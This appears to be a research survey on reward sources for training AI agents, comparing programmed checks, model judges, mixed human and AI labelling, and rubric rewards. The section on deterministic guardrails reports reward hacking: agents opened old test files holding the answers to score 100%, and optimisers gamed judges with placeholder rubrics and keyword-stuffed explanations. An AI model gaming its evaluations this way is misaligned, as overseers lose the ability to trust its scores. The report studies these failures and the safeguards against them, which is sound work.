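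Giving the step labels more influence has produced mixed results. Another version of SeekJudge gave each step its own reward instead of using an average. Its test success differed from the standard version's by −10.0 to +10.3 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Zhai and colleagues varied the weight given to a judge's good-or-bad labels on steps. With a weight of 0.30, their agent reached 45% success after 20 training steps, against 28% without the labels. By the end of training, it had fallen to 43%, while the agent trained without labels had reached 55%. Agents trained with weights of 0.10 and 0.20 finished at about 59%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the heavier weight made the agent overfit the judge's labels at the expense of the task.

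### The training comparison on OSWorld

*SeekJudge* tested whether its judge's reward could replace a programmed one. It used OSWorld, a collection of tasks in real desktop software that comes with programmed checks. The tasks covered the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system, with 12 to 24 training tasks in each domain and about as many for testing. For each domain and each of two base models, it trained separate agents for 75 steps with GRPO, changing only the source of the reward. The rewards came from the programmed checks, SeekJudge's judge, and two other judges. Of those two, CUAJudge reads many screenshots together, and OS-Themis divides the work among several agents.

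| Source of the reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | 22.91% | 30.15% |
| CUAJudge | 24.50% | 25.11% |
| OS-Themis | 22.53% | 25.63% |
| SeekJudge | 27.99% | 31.63% |

Each figure is an average over the three domains and five tests spaced 15 training steps apart, so it reflects performance throughout training, not just the final agent's.

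SeekJudge led the checks by 3.3 points on average. Repeated training runs differed by a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which gives a standard error for the average lead over six pairs of agents:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2.0 \times \sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.15$$

The average lead is nearly three times this error, but much more of it came from UI-TARS than from Qwen3-VL. With only three pairs per model, the same formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The 5.1-point lead on UI-TARS is about three times that, while the 1.5-point lead on Qwen3-VL is smaller than the error. On Qwen3-VL's operating-system tasks, the checks did better, with 26.67% against 24.17%. The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which could matter a good deal with so few in each domain.

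Results with the other judges show that the choice of judge matters. CUAJudge did slightly better than the programmed checks on UI-TARS. On Qwen3-VL, both CUAJudge and OS-Themis did 4.5 to 5 points worse than the checks, so replacing working checks with an ordinary judge would have made that agent worse.

On the training tasks, however, agents trained on the checks did best. With Qwen3-VL, they scored 56.15%, against 48.91% for agents trained with SeekJudge. With two dozen tasks or fewer, an agent can learn the peculiarities of each task instead of skills that carry over to others. SeekJudge's graded scores may have reduced this effect, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. A yes or no from SeekJudge also beat the checks, by 35.94% to 30.43%, in the one setting where the researchers tried it, UI-TARS on Impress.

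There are two larger caveats. First, the programmed checks also graded the test, so nobody measured whether people would have accepted more of the agents' work. This grading should have favoured the agents trained on the checks, though, which makes SeekJudge's lead more impressive. Second, SeekJudge's pass rate rose somewhat faster during training than the pass rate under the checks.

SeekJudge also depended on the checks. Before training, the researchers fitted the conversion from ratings to run score on about 1,000 runs from the untrained agents, using the checks' results as labels. A team without checks couldn't do this, so the researchers also tried a conversion fitted on other collections of runs, again with UI-TARS on Impress. This version reached 36.52%, compared with 38.84% for the calibrated version and 30.43% for the checks. That is encouraging, but the calibrated version had its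 largest lead over the checks in this setting, so the other version's lead might be smaller elsewhere.

### When a judge and a check disagree

A higher score from a judge could mean that the judge is too generous or that the check is too strict. To find out which is more common, *SeekJudge* had a Codex judge score about 1,000 runs from an existing benchmark that already had programmed verdicts. The two disagreed on 71 runs. A person reviewed these without knowing which verdict came from which source, and sided with the judge on 48 and with the check on 23. If both sources had been equally reliable on the disputed runs, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

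The review is less conclusive than it seems because it covered about 7% of the runs and couldn't detect cases where the judge and the check made the same mistake. The Codex judge was also an expensive one, not the small model that supplied the rewards in the training comparison.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite with their own checks, which agreed with human reviewers more closely than a model judge did. The difference was clearest where success depended on small details of an application's internal state. Their checks had been tested and repaired over several rounds, and the researchers kept only tasks whose results a program could inspect. Both findings can be right, because a well-tested check can be more accurate than a judge on the tasks that suit it, while the checks in an older benchmark may contain enough faults for a good judge to correct them. In AgentRewardBench, a set of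 web runs with human verdicts, programmed rules also missed many real successes.

### The case for deterministic guardrails

Accuracy on a fixed set of runs doesn't show how a grader holds up when something is trying to raise its scores. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that improve themselves automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts and partly for rating code. In these systems a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt, or a judge's, and keeps the changes that raise the score. Wahi found eleven ways in which the score went wrong, in four classes:

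| Class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | A code library contained passwords and silently discarded errors | The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling |
| Harness and metric failures | The optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, and software filled in the missing ratings with 3s | The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the broken prompt won |
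| Ground-truth errors | A data fault labelled a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant | The optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt |
| Reward hacking | Agents opened files from earlier tests that contained the answers | Agents scored 100% on tests where their real ability was far lower |

The cached answer key produced the largest false gains. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the same agents scored 100% when they could read the old files and 68.1% when they could not. Wahi noticed because the agents had passed a case with a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis could produce. A programmed comparison with the same answer key would have accepted the copied answers too, so this failure is a reason to isolate agents from test files and has little bearing on the choice between judges and checks.

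In another case, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and favoured certain key terms. The optimiser was not told about this preference, but its search for higher scores led it to change the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

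Improving the judge was also difficult. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 code directories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of them, but it matched only 51.9% on the full suite of 54. If the full suite includes the 15, as its description implies, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Senior engineers had rated the 15, but a model calibrated on their ratings had labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may reflect errors in those labels rather than less agreement with people. Four rounds of more detailed scoring instructions did not improve the match, but asking the judge for its reasons before the rating instead of after it raised the match from 42.6% to 51.9%.

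Wahi concludes that deterministic rules should make the final decision, with a model judge only advising. If a mechanical test rejects a change, a model's approval cannot overrule it. Other safeguards hide some test cases from the optimiser and include impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the quick mechanical tests and a model's review, and only a fresh run of the test suite showed that they made the agent worse. One of them cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

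These observations come from one company's systems, which used a single family of models and mostly had fewer than 20 test cases per suite. The optimiser rewrote prompts and didn't train a model's weights, so such failures could occur at quite a different rate in reinforcement learning. The catalogue also includes faults in ordinary code. One program crashed on correct answers in an unexpected format, and another rejected correct quotations because they left out too many words. The catalogue is strong evidence that any automatic score needs independent testing, but weaker evidence that programmed checks are better than judges.

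### Which tasks favour which source

The choice depends partly on where the evidence of success lies, and partly on how often the agent will repeat each task.

| Feature of the task | Usually better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in a database, file or setting | Programmed check | Screenshots may not show it |
| Many different results would satisfy the user | Model judge | Code can't list them all |
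| The agent repeats a small set of tasks | Programmed check | Many runs share the cost of writing it |
| The tasks span many applications or live websites | Model judge | Each would need its own code and upkeep |
| A convincing explanation could hide a failure | Programmed check | Wording doesn't affect it |

Even a check that takes a long time to write can require little human work per run if the same tasks are repeated often. In the *SeekJudge* comparison, training used 4,800 runs of 24 Impress tasks, or about 200 runs per task. A check that took an hour to write would need only 18 seconds of human work per run. By contrast, the runs used to train SeekJudge itself covered 10,905 tasks in 1,473 applications, and almost none of the tasks were repeated. Writing a check for each one would have been impractical.

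Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that require judgment. For the flight change, a database query can confirm the date, the cabin and the card. A model judge is better suited to decide whether the agent explained the options clearly and whether a nine-hour layover was a reasonable choice. If both must approve a run, each can catch false successes that the other misses. The drawback is that the programmed check's mistaken rejections stand, even when the judge could have corrected them. This tradeoff is often worthwhile on hard tasks, where false successes do the most damage. If the checks are old or poorly tested, people need to review their rejections before the checks are allowed to veto runs.

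## Dividing the labelling between people and models

A developer who can afford human labels for only some examples has to decide which ones people should label. One option is to give each example to whichever would judge it better, a person or a model, and to use the cheaper one when they would judge it equally well. Nobody can be certain in advance which will be right about an unlabelled example, so the developer has to estimate this, and methods of dividing the work differ mainly in how the estimate is made.

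### Human labels for one quality, AI labels for another

An early mixture divided the labels by subject. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. People compared answers for helpfulness, and a language model compared them for harmlessness. The language model received a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, two candidate answers, and a principle from a written list of about ten, the "constitution", and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a single preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) on both sets of comparisons and used its scores as the reward.

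Cost wasn't the only reason for using AI labels. In an earlier project, crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. With AI labels, the researchers could change the standard by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new human labels. Crowd workers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, but the researchers had told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which helped the new assistant. The experiment also didn't test whether this was the best way to split the labelling. Bai and colleagues noted that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but they wanted to show that AI labels for harmlessness could work alone.

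Anthropic's descriptions of its training have become vaguer. In the 2025 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, but gave no proportions. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described the process only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", though it mentioned that crowd workers help with "preference selection". The October edition of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) is just as general about the Claude 5.5 models, but mentions an automated system that graded Claude's work on code during some training exercises.

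None of these descriptions gives the share of labels that came from people, the tasks that people and models each labelled, or the source of rewards for long agent runs, so evidence on how to divide the work has to come from research papers.

### Predicting which mix will work

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, assign each example to a person or a model, but they choose the assignment by predicting how good a reward model the whole collection will produce. Their system is called HyPER. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a post about the same work, describes the procedure:

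1. The researchers built MultiPref, a collection of just over 10,000 prompts, each with a pair of answers. Crowd workers and GPT-4 both labelled every pair, so either label was available for any item.
2. They made trial mixes in which some items had the human label and the rest had GPT-4's. They trained a reward model on each mix and scored it on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.
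3. They described each mix by counting the human-labelled items with certain features, such as a prompt of a given length or two very similar answers. A regression then learned to predict the RewardBench score from these counts.
4. For a given dataset, the system simulates many possible assignments and predicts the score of each without training a reward model.
5. It picks the assignment with the highest predicted score, sends the chosen items to people, and gives the rest to the model.

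The regression is quadratic. For a single feature that occurs in $n$ of the human-labelled items, the predicted score has the form

$$\hat s = a + bn + cn^2$$

If $c$ is negative, each additional human label on items of that kind helps less than the one before, and eventually more labels lower the predicted score. The system can therefore recommend human labels for only some complex prompts.

On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. The best mixes beat both all-human and all-AI labelling by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, and the advantage held on other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models.

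The RewardBench gains probably overstate the benefit, because HyPER chooses its mixes to raise that score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently come with gains on other tests. When Miranda and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the mixed labels gave a smaller advantage of 2% to 3%. HyPER also needs a large set of examples with both human and AI labels before it can save anything. A team that switched to a stronger AI labeller would have to collect new AI labels and fit the regression again.

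### Finding labels that are probably wrong

A different approach is to let a model label everything first, then look for its mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model $\hat r$ on its choices. For each pair, they then calculated how strongly the reward model favoured the answer that GPT-4o had chosen:

$$\Delta = \hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected})$$

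The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share, so a label's margin is large and positive if it fits these patterns and small or negative if it conflicts with them. The system therefore sends pairs with low margins to people. It reverses the labels with the very lowest margins itself, because the reward model's scores strongly favour the opposite label.

The next round trains a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on GPT-4o's labels with high margins. It leaves out much of the data in the middle of the range, where the labels are doubtful. On HH-RLHF, a collection of assistant conversations, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

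The researchers also trained language models on the resulting labels and compared their answers with those of a model that had received no preference training:

| Source of the labels | Share of human labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random items labelled by people | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
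| People alone | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the items clearly worked better than picking them at random. The lead over all-human labels is less certain, because another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided which answers won. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this lead to their method filtering out some of the noise in the human labels.

How the method used the human labels mattered as much as which items people labelled. In a separate experiment on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and filtering, the same number of human labels raised accuracy only to 75.8%, and with no human labels it reached 75.7%.

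This approach can find only mistakes that conflict with the other labels. If a judge always accepts booking runs that end at "submitted", the reward model will learn that such runs are good and give the wrong labels high margins. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ask people to check a sample from the high-margin region, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to reveal gross misunderstandings of the task.

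### Extending a small set of human labels

Liu and colleagues use human labels to direct and instruct the AI labellers. They collected 40 million pairs of answers from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. In the first stage, which produced about a million pairs over eight rounds, people verified a small "gold" set and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the system then looked for $k$ similar unverified pairs:

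$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. A wrong prediction adds eight similar pairs, a correct one with $p = 0.6$ adds four, and a correct one with $p = 0.9$ adds one. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their prompts. In the second stage, reward models and language models filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labels.

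In tests on the first round, filtering the data with language models alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them alone, and required no additional human labels.

The benefit of human labels also depended on the information and tools annotators had. The same annotators labelled three comparable batches under different conditions. The starting reward model scored 71.0, and its score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines, code execution and AI assistants, with people still making the final decision. Before this experiment,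 reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the unaided labels may be noise. For an agent that changes flights, the equivalent of these tools might be access to the customer's list of bookings.

### Consulting a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a reward model that learned from 6,766 human comparisons judges the routine cases. DeepSeek-R1, which is slower and more expensive, judges the cases on which the reward model is uncertain. People provide only the original comparisons and label nothing during training.

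The method separates two reasons for uncertainty. Two answers may be so close in quality that people would disagree, in which case a stronger judge may not help much. Or they may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case a stronger judge may do better. The routing rule uses a measure of the second kind:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the two answers, $\Sigma$ records how well the training data covers different directions in that representation, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The judge decides if $u$ is above a chosen threshold, and the reward model decides otherwise.

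On RM-Bench, a test in which style often distracts from content, the researchers compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, routed by uncertainty | Accuracy, routed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

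The judge was better almost everywhere on this test, so calling it usually helped, and the rule mainly saved money. On the chat questions in RewardBench, however, the reward model scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%, while a mixture that sent 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs to the judge scored 98.3%. A mixture can beat both models if they make different mistakes and the rule sends each example to the one more likely to be right.

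The effect on a trained model was smaller. After reinforcement learning with the reward model alone, a small language model won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. It won 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs were routed to the judge by uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were routed at random. Comparing pairs would also take more work for agents. Xu, Lu and colleagues generated four answers per prompt, which makes six pairs, but a group of eight agent runs makes 28, and each comparison would involve two long records. They suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people as well, but did not test this.

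### What has been tried on agent runs

Nearly all the evidence for routing comes from single chat responses and summaries. Agent runs take much longer to read and may not show the information needed to judge them, so results from chat don't reliably predict how many human labels an agent would need or how accurate those labels would be.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided the labelling of real agent runs between models and people. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently decided whether each agent had really failed and, if so, which of nine kinds of mistake was responsible. Two groups of people labelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. The researchers accepted the models' shared answer for the other 46.

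People therefore had to read 69% of the runs, about ten times the share in *RLTHF*. This was partly because the labels were detailed, and two models can agree that a run failed but disagree about why. Even so, using disagreement between judges to choose which runs people read may save much less work on agent runs than the chat experiments suggest. Dong and colleagues were auditing the benchmarks and did not train an agent on the labels. They found that 23 of the 150 recorded failures were not the agent's fault.

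*EARS* (2026) concerns agents within a larger system that need to recognise when they should not handle a request. People label a starting set of interactions between users and agents, and developers revise a judge model's instructions until it agrees with these labels often enough, for example 80% of the time. The judge then labels a much larger set for fine-tuning. This divides the work by stage rather than selecting individual interactions for human review. A judge that just meets an 80% threshold could still mislabel one interaction in five.

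Human labellers already use disagreement to decide where to focus their effort, as in the extra review of disputed runs for *OSReward*. But no experiment seems to have compared an agent trained with human labels on the runs its judge is least sure about with one trained with the same number of human labels on random runs.

### When human review reduces the error

An invented example shows what such an experiment would need to measure. Suppose that a model judge errs on 10% of an agent's runs. People, who err on 5%, review the 15% of runs on which the judge is least confident, and their verdicts replace the judge's. Let $e_J$ and $e_H$ be the error rates of the judge and the people, $f$ the share of runs that people review, and $c$ the share of the judge's errors that those runs contain. The total error rate is

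$$E = (1-c)\,e_J + f\,e_H$$

For 1,000 runs, the judge makes 100 errors and people review 150 runs:

| Share of the judge's errors in the reviewed runs | Judge's errors that remain | Errors by the reviewers | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 7.5 | 4.75% |
| 15% | 85 | 7.5 | 9.25% |

In the first case, the mixture is slightly more accurate than people labelling every run. In the second, using the judge's confidence to choose runs for review is no better than choosing them at random, and the same amount of human work removes less than a tenth of the error. If the reviewed runs contained under 7.5% of the judge's errors, people would introduce more mistakes than they corrected.

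The example assumes that people are as accurate on doubtful runs as on ordinary ones, which is probably optimistic. If they err on 20% of the reviewed runs, the total in the first case rises to 7%. People would have to review 720 of the 4,800 agent runs in the small training run described earlier. That would take 60 hours at five minutes each, or 564 hours at the 47 minutes that the *OSReward* labels required.

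The benefit of routing therefore depends on whether the judge is less confident when its verdict is wrong. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an inexpensive judge passed its less confident verdicts to a stronger model. The figure for this judge was 84% on pairs of answers matched for style and 76% in another test. If the confidence scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, these figures would give total errors of about 5.2% and 6.5% in the invented example. Both are useful improvements on 10%, though neither matches the favourable case.

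A model judge's confidence can reveal some of its mistakes but not others. When the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its confidence was 0.9 or higher on only three of those. But on prose with no reference answer, every model judge they tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance. If a judge is equally confident about false successes in agent runs, the most damaging errors would not reach human reviewers, who may also miss some of them.

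Developers can set the confidence threshold using examples whose correct labels they know. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for factual questions. Its judge searches the web when uncertain, and passes the question to a person if it is still uncertain. The researchers choose both thresholds so that a statistical upper limit on the error rate stays below a target. This takes a fair number of examples, because even if a judge makes no mistakes on 100 confident verdicts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3%. The limit also applies only to examples like those used to set it. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the agent's runs, so developers would need to label new random samples throughout training, including runs on which the judge was confident.

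## People write the criteria and models apply them

If people judge the doubtful runs, they have to keep reading runs for as long as training lasts. They can instead decide beforehand what counts as success and have a model apply those criteria to every run. They usually write the criteria as a rubric, a term borrowed from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separate from one another, and specific enough for different graders to check each one independently.

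### From criteria to a reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the run meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. The criterion's weight, $w_i$, is negative if the criterion describes behaviour to avoid. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

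Suppose that somebody asks a research agent whether a subsidy for heat pumps led to more installations. An invented rubric and one run's results might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives official figures from before and after the subsidy | 5 | Yes |
| Compares the region with one that had no subsidy | 4 | No |
| Links every figure to a page that the agent opened | 3 | Yes |
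| Names a weakness in the evidence | 2 | Yes |
| Stays under 1,000 words | 1 | Yes |
| Makes a claim that its source doesn't support | −4 | Yes |

The reward is (5 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 4) / 15, or 0.47. Without the unsupported claim it would have been 0.73.

A weighted sum lets an agent make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A run with no official figures that meets all the other positive criteria scores 10/15, or 0.67. A run that gives only the figures and the comparison scores 0.60, though it comes closer to answering the question. One remedy is to combine the figures and the comparison into a single item and award its 9 points only when a run meets both. The run without the figures then falls to 0.40, and the other stays at 0.60.

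The judge can also misapply a well-written criterion. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic graders with human verdicts on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. The paper's own grader, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reached an F1 score of 0.86, about the same as the best existing grader, and cost a fifth as much.

### Experts explain their grades

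A small number of expert judgments can be enough to produce a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rewrite a user's question before a search system handles it. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, based on whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, with weights the experts helped set: keeping the meaning of the question (0.35), keeping important names and dates (0.25), adding terms that narrow the search (0.25), and producing a clean query (0.15).

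A model judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The full reward combines the rubric score with a retrieval score, which code computes from the position of passages that contain a known answer:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The researchers tried setting $a$ to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, so the rubric supplied between 15% and 45% of the reward. They trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 79,000 questions. Although the team works at Vanguard, an investment company, the questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge collection.

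| Reward | Answer in the top three results | Groups of eight with unequal rewards, before training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.91% | – |
| 1 for a hit, 0 for a miss | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 74.00% | 44.6% |

The graded retrieval score gave GRPO many more groups to learn from, but an agent trained on that score alone did no better than searching with the original questions. Adding the rubric raised the result by about two points, and all three values of $a$ gave nearly the same gain. The 6-point improvement that Bansal and colleagues highlight is measured against training with the 0-or-1 reward, which made search worse than using the original questions.

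Two model judges that had no access to the rubric also gave slightly higher scores to answers based on the new searches, so the agent had not merely learned what its own grader scores highly. But the researchers didn't test a rubric written by a model without expert help, so the gain may come as much from having sensible criteria as from the experts. The agent also took only one action per question, far fewer than an agent needs to book a flight.

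### A model drafts and people revise

A model can also write the rubrics, with people correcting its drafts. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *RUBAS*, when they trained agents to use tools safely. They defined ten kinds of harm, six patterns of failure and a set of templates for criteria. GPT-5.1 then wrote 2,353 training tasks and a rubric for each. People revised the rubrics for a sample of 200 tasks to check the model's work, but training used the model's versions.

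Each rubric covers up to four areas: the choice of tools, the information passed to them, the safety of the reply, and helpfulness. The weights depend on the task. For harmful requests, the choice of tools has a weight of 3 and helpfulness has a weight of 0. For harmless ones, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. Code evaluates nearly every criterion, for example by checking whether the agent called a forbidden tool. A model judge decides only whether a reply counts as a refusal.

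Training reduced the average risk score of Qwen3-8B on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, which mainly checked for refusals and tool calls, reduced it to 24.2%. The agent's score on ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The risk scores of two other models fell less, from 54.8% to 24.8% and from 37.1% to 28.2%.

In one example, a user asked the agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. Most agents trained by other methods deleted apps, while the RUBAS agent took the safer step of asking which ones to remove. Loye and colleagues say that it recognised the risk of losing data, but the reason it gave was that it had no way to check the apps' sizes.

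The human revisions made GPT-5.1's draft rubrics stricter, mostly by tightening criteria that were vague or too permissive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the revisions changed scores by 0.115 on average, mostly downward. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, scores differed between versions by a similar amount, 0.120, but in no consistent direction. Because people started from GPT-5.1's drafts, its scores probably looked closer to human judgment than they would have otherwise. Nobody trained an agent on the revised rubrics, so their effect on behaviour is unknown.

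### A model learns to write rubrics from preferences

Open-ended research reports are hard to grade with one fixed list of criteria, because a good legal report and a good scientific one need different things. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write a new rubric for each question. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same question. At least three of 16 experts compared each pair, and the report most of them preferred was labeled the better one.

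For each question, the rubric writer proposes several rubrics. A second model rates both reports on every criterion, and each report's score is the weighted average of its ratings. A rubric earns +1 if the report that the experts preferred scores higher, and −1 otherwise. The rubric's format and a model's rating of its quality make up smaller parts of the reward. GRPO then makes the writer more likely to produce the rubrics that earned higher rewards.

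The researchers tested the rubrics on new pairs of reports, then used them to train a research agent:

| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with experts' choices | Trained agent's score on DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People, one general rubric | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, one per question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Model trained on preferences, one per question | 65.7% | 49.3 |

Before this training, the agent scored 41.8. The general, human-written rubric did no better than chance at predicting which report experts would prefer, so tailoring the criteria to the question mattered more here than having people write them. The trained rubric writer was only five percentage points more accurate than GPT-5 but produced an agent that scored much higher on the benchmark. Model judges graded that benchmark too, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer the new reports by a similar margin.

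Two experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for the rubric writer. That limit is probably too low, because the labels are majority votes. The votes were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and two-to-one on the rest, so an average expert matched the majority on about 86% of pairs, counting their own vote. The trained rubrics may therefore still miss much of what experts agree on.

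### Spreading the score over a long run

A rubric score still gives every action in a run the same credit unless the training method divides it up. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use the judge's reasons to do this. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps that an agent operates by writing code, without using its programmed tests as rewards. The procedure for each task is:

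1. The agent makes six attempts.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4, proposes criteria from the instruction, then adds others after reading each run. These cover subgoals that the run revealed and mistakes that the agent made. The system merges the proposals and removes duplicates.
3. The judge scores each finished run once against the whole list. It marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible.
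4. The system drops any criterion that no run failed, since it can't distinguish between the runs.
5. With $p_i$ passes and $f_i$ failures, run $i$ receives the reward

$$R_i = \frac{p_i-f_i}{p_i+f_i}$$

6. GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages, and DRACO redistributes each run's advantage over its steps.

Because the criteria come from the latest runs, they change as the agent improves. The redistribution starts with the quality of each step, $Q_j$, which is the share of criteria citing step $j$ that the run passed. Steps that no criterion cites receive the average quality. In a run with a positive advantage, the weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$, so good steps get most of the credit. In a run with a negative advantage it is $1-Q_j$, so bad steps get most of the blame. Each token in step $j$ then receives

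$$a_j = A_i\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps. An invented run with three steps shows the effect:

| Step | Tokens | Share of criteria passed | Advantage per token if $A_i = 1$ | Advantage per token if $A_i = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the official figures | 100 | 1 | +2.67 | 0 |
| Compares two regions | 200 | 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
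| Makes an unsupported claim | 100 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |

The total over all 400 tokens is still 400 or −400, as in ordinary GRPO. Dividing by $n_j$ keeps a step from gaining influence just by being long.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks, then used programmed tests to measure the share of new tasks it completed. They also tried it on *τ-bench*'s banking tasks without further training.

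| Source of the reward | AppWorld, standard test | AppWorld, unfamiliar apps | *τ-bench* banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Programmed tests, 0 or 1 | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric, no step credit | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Changing rubrics, no step credit | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| DRACO | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
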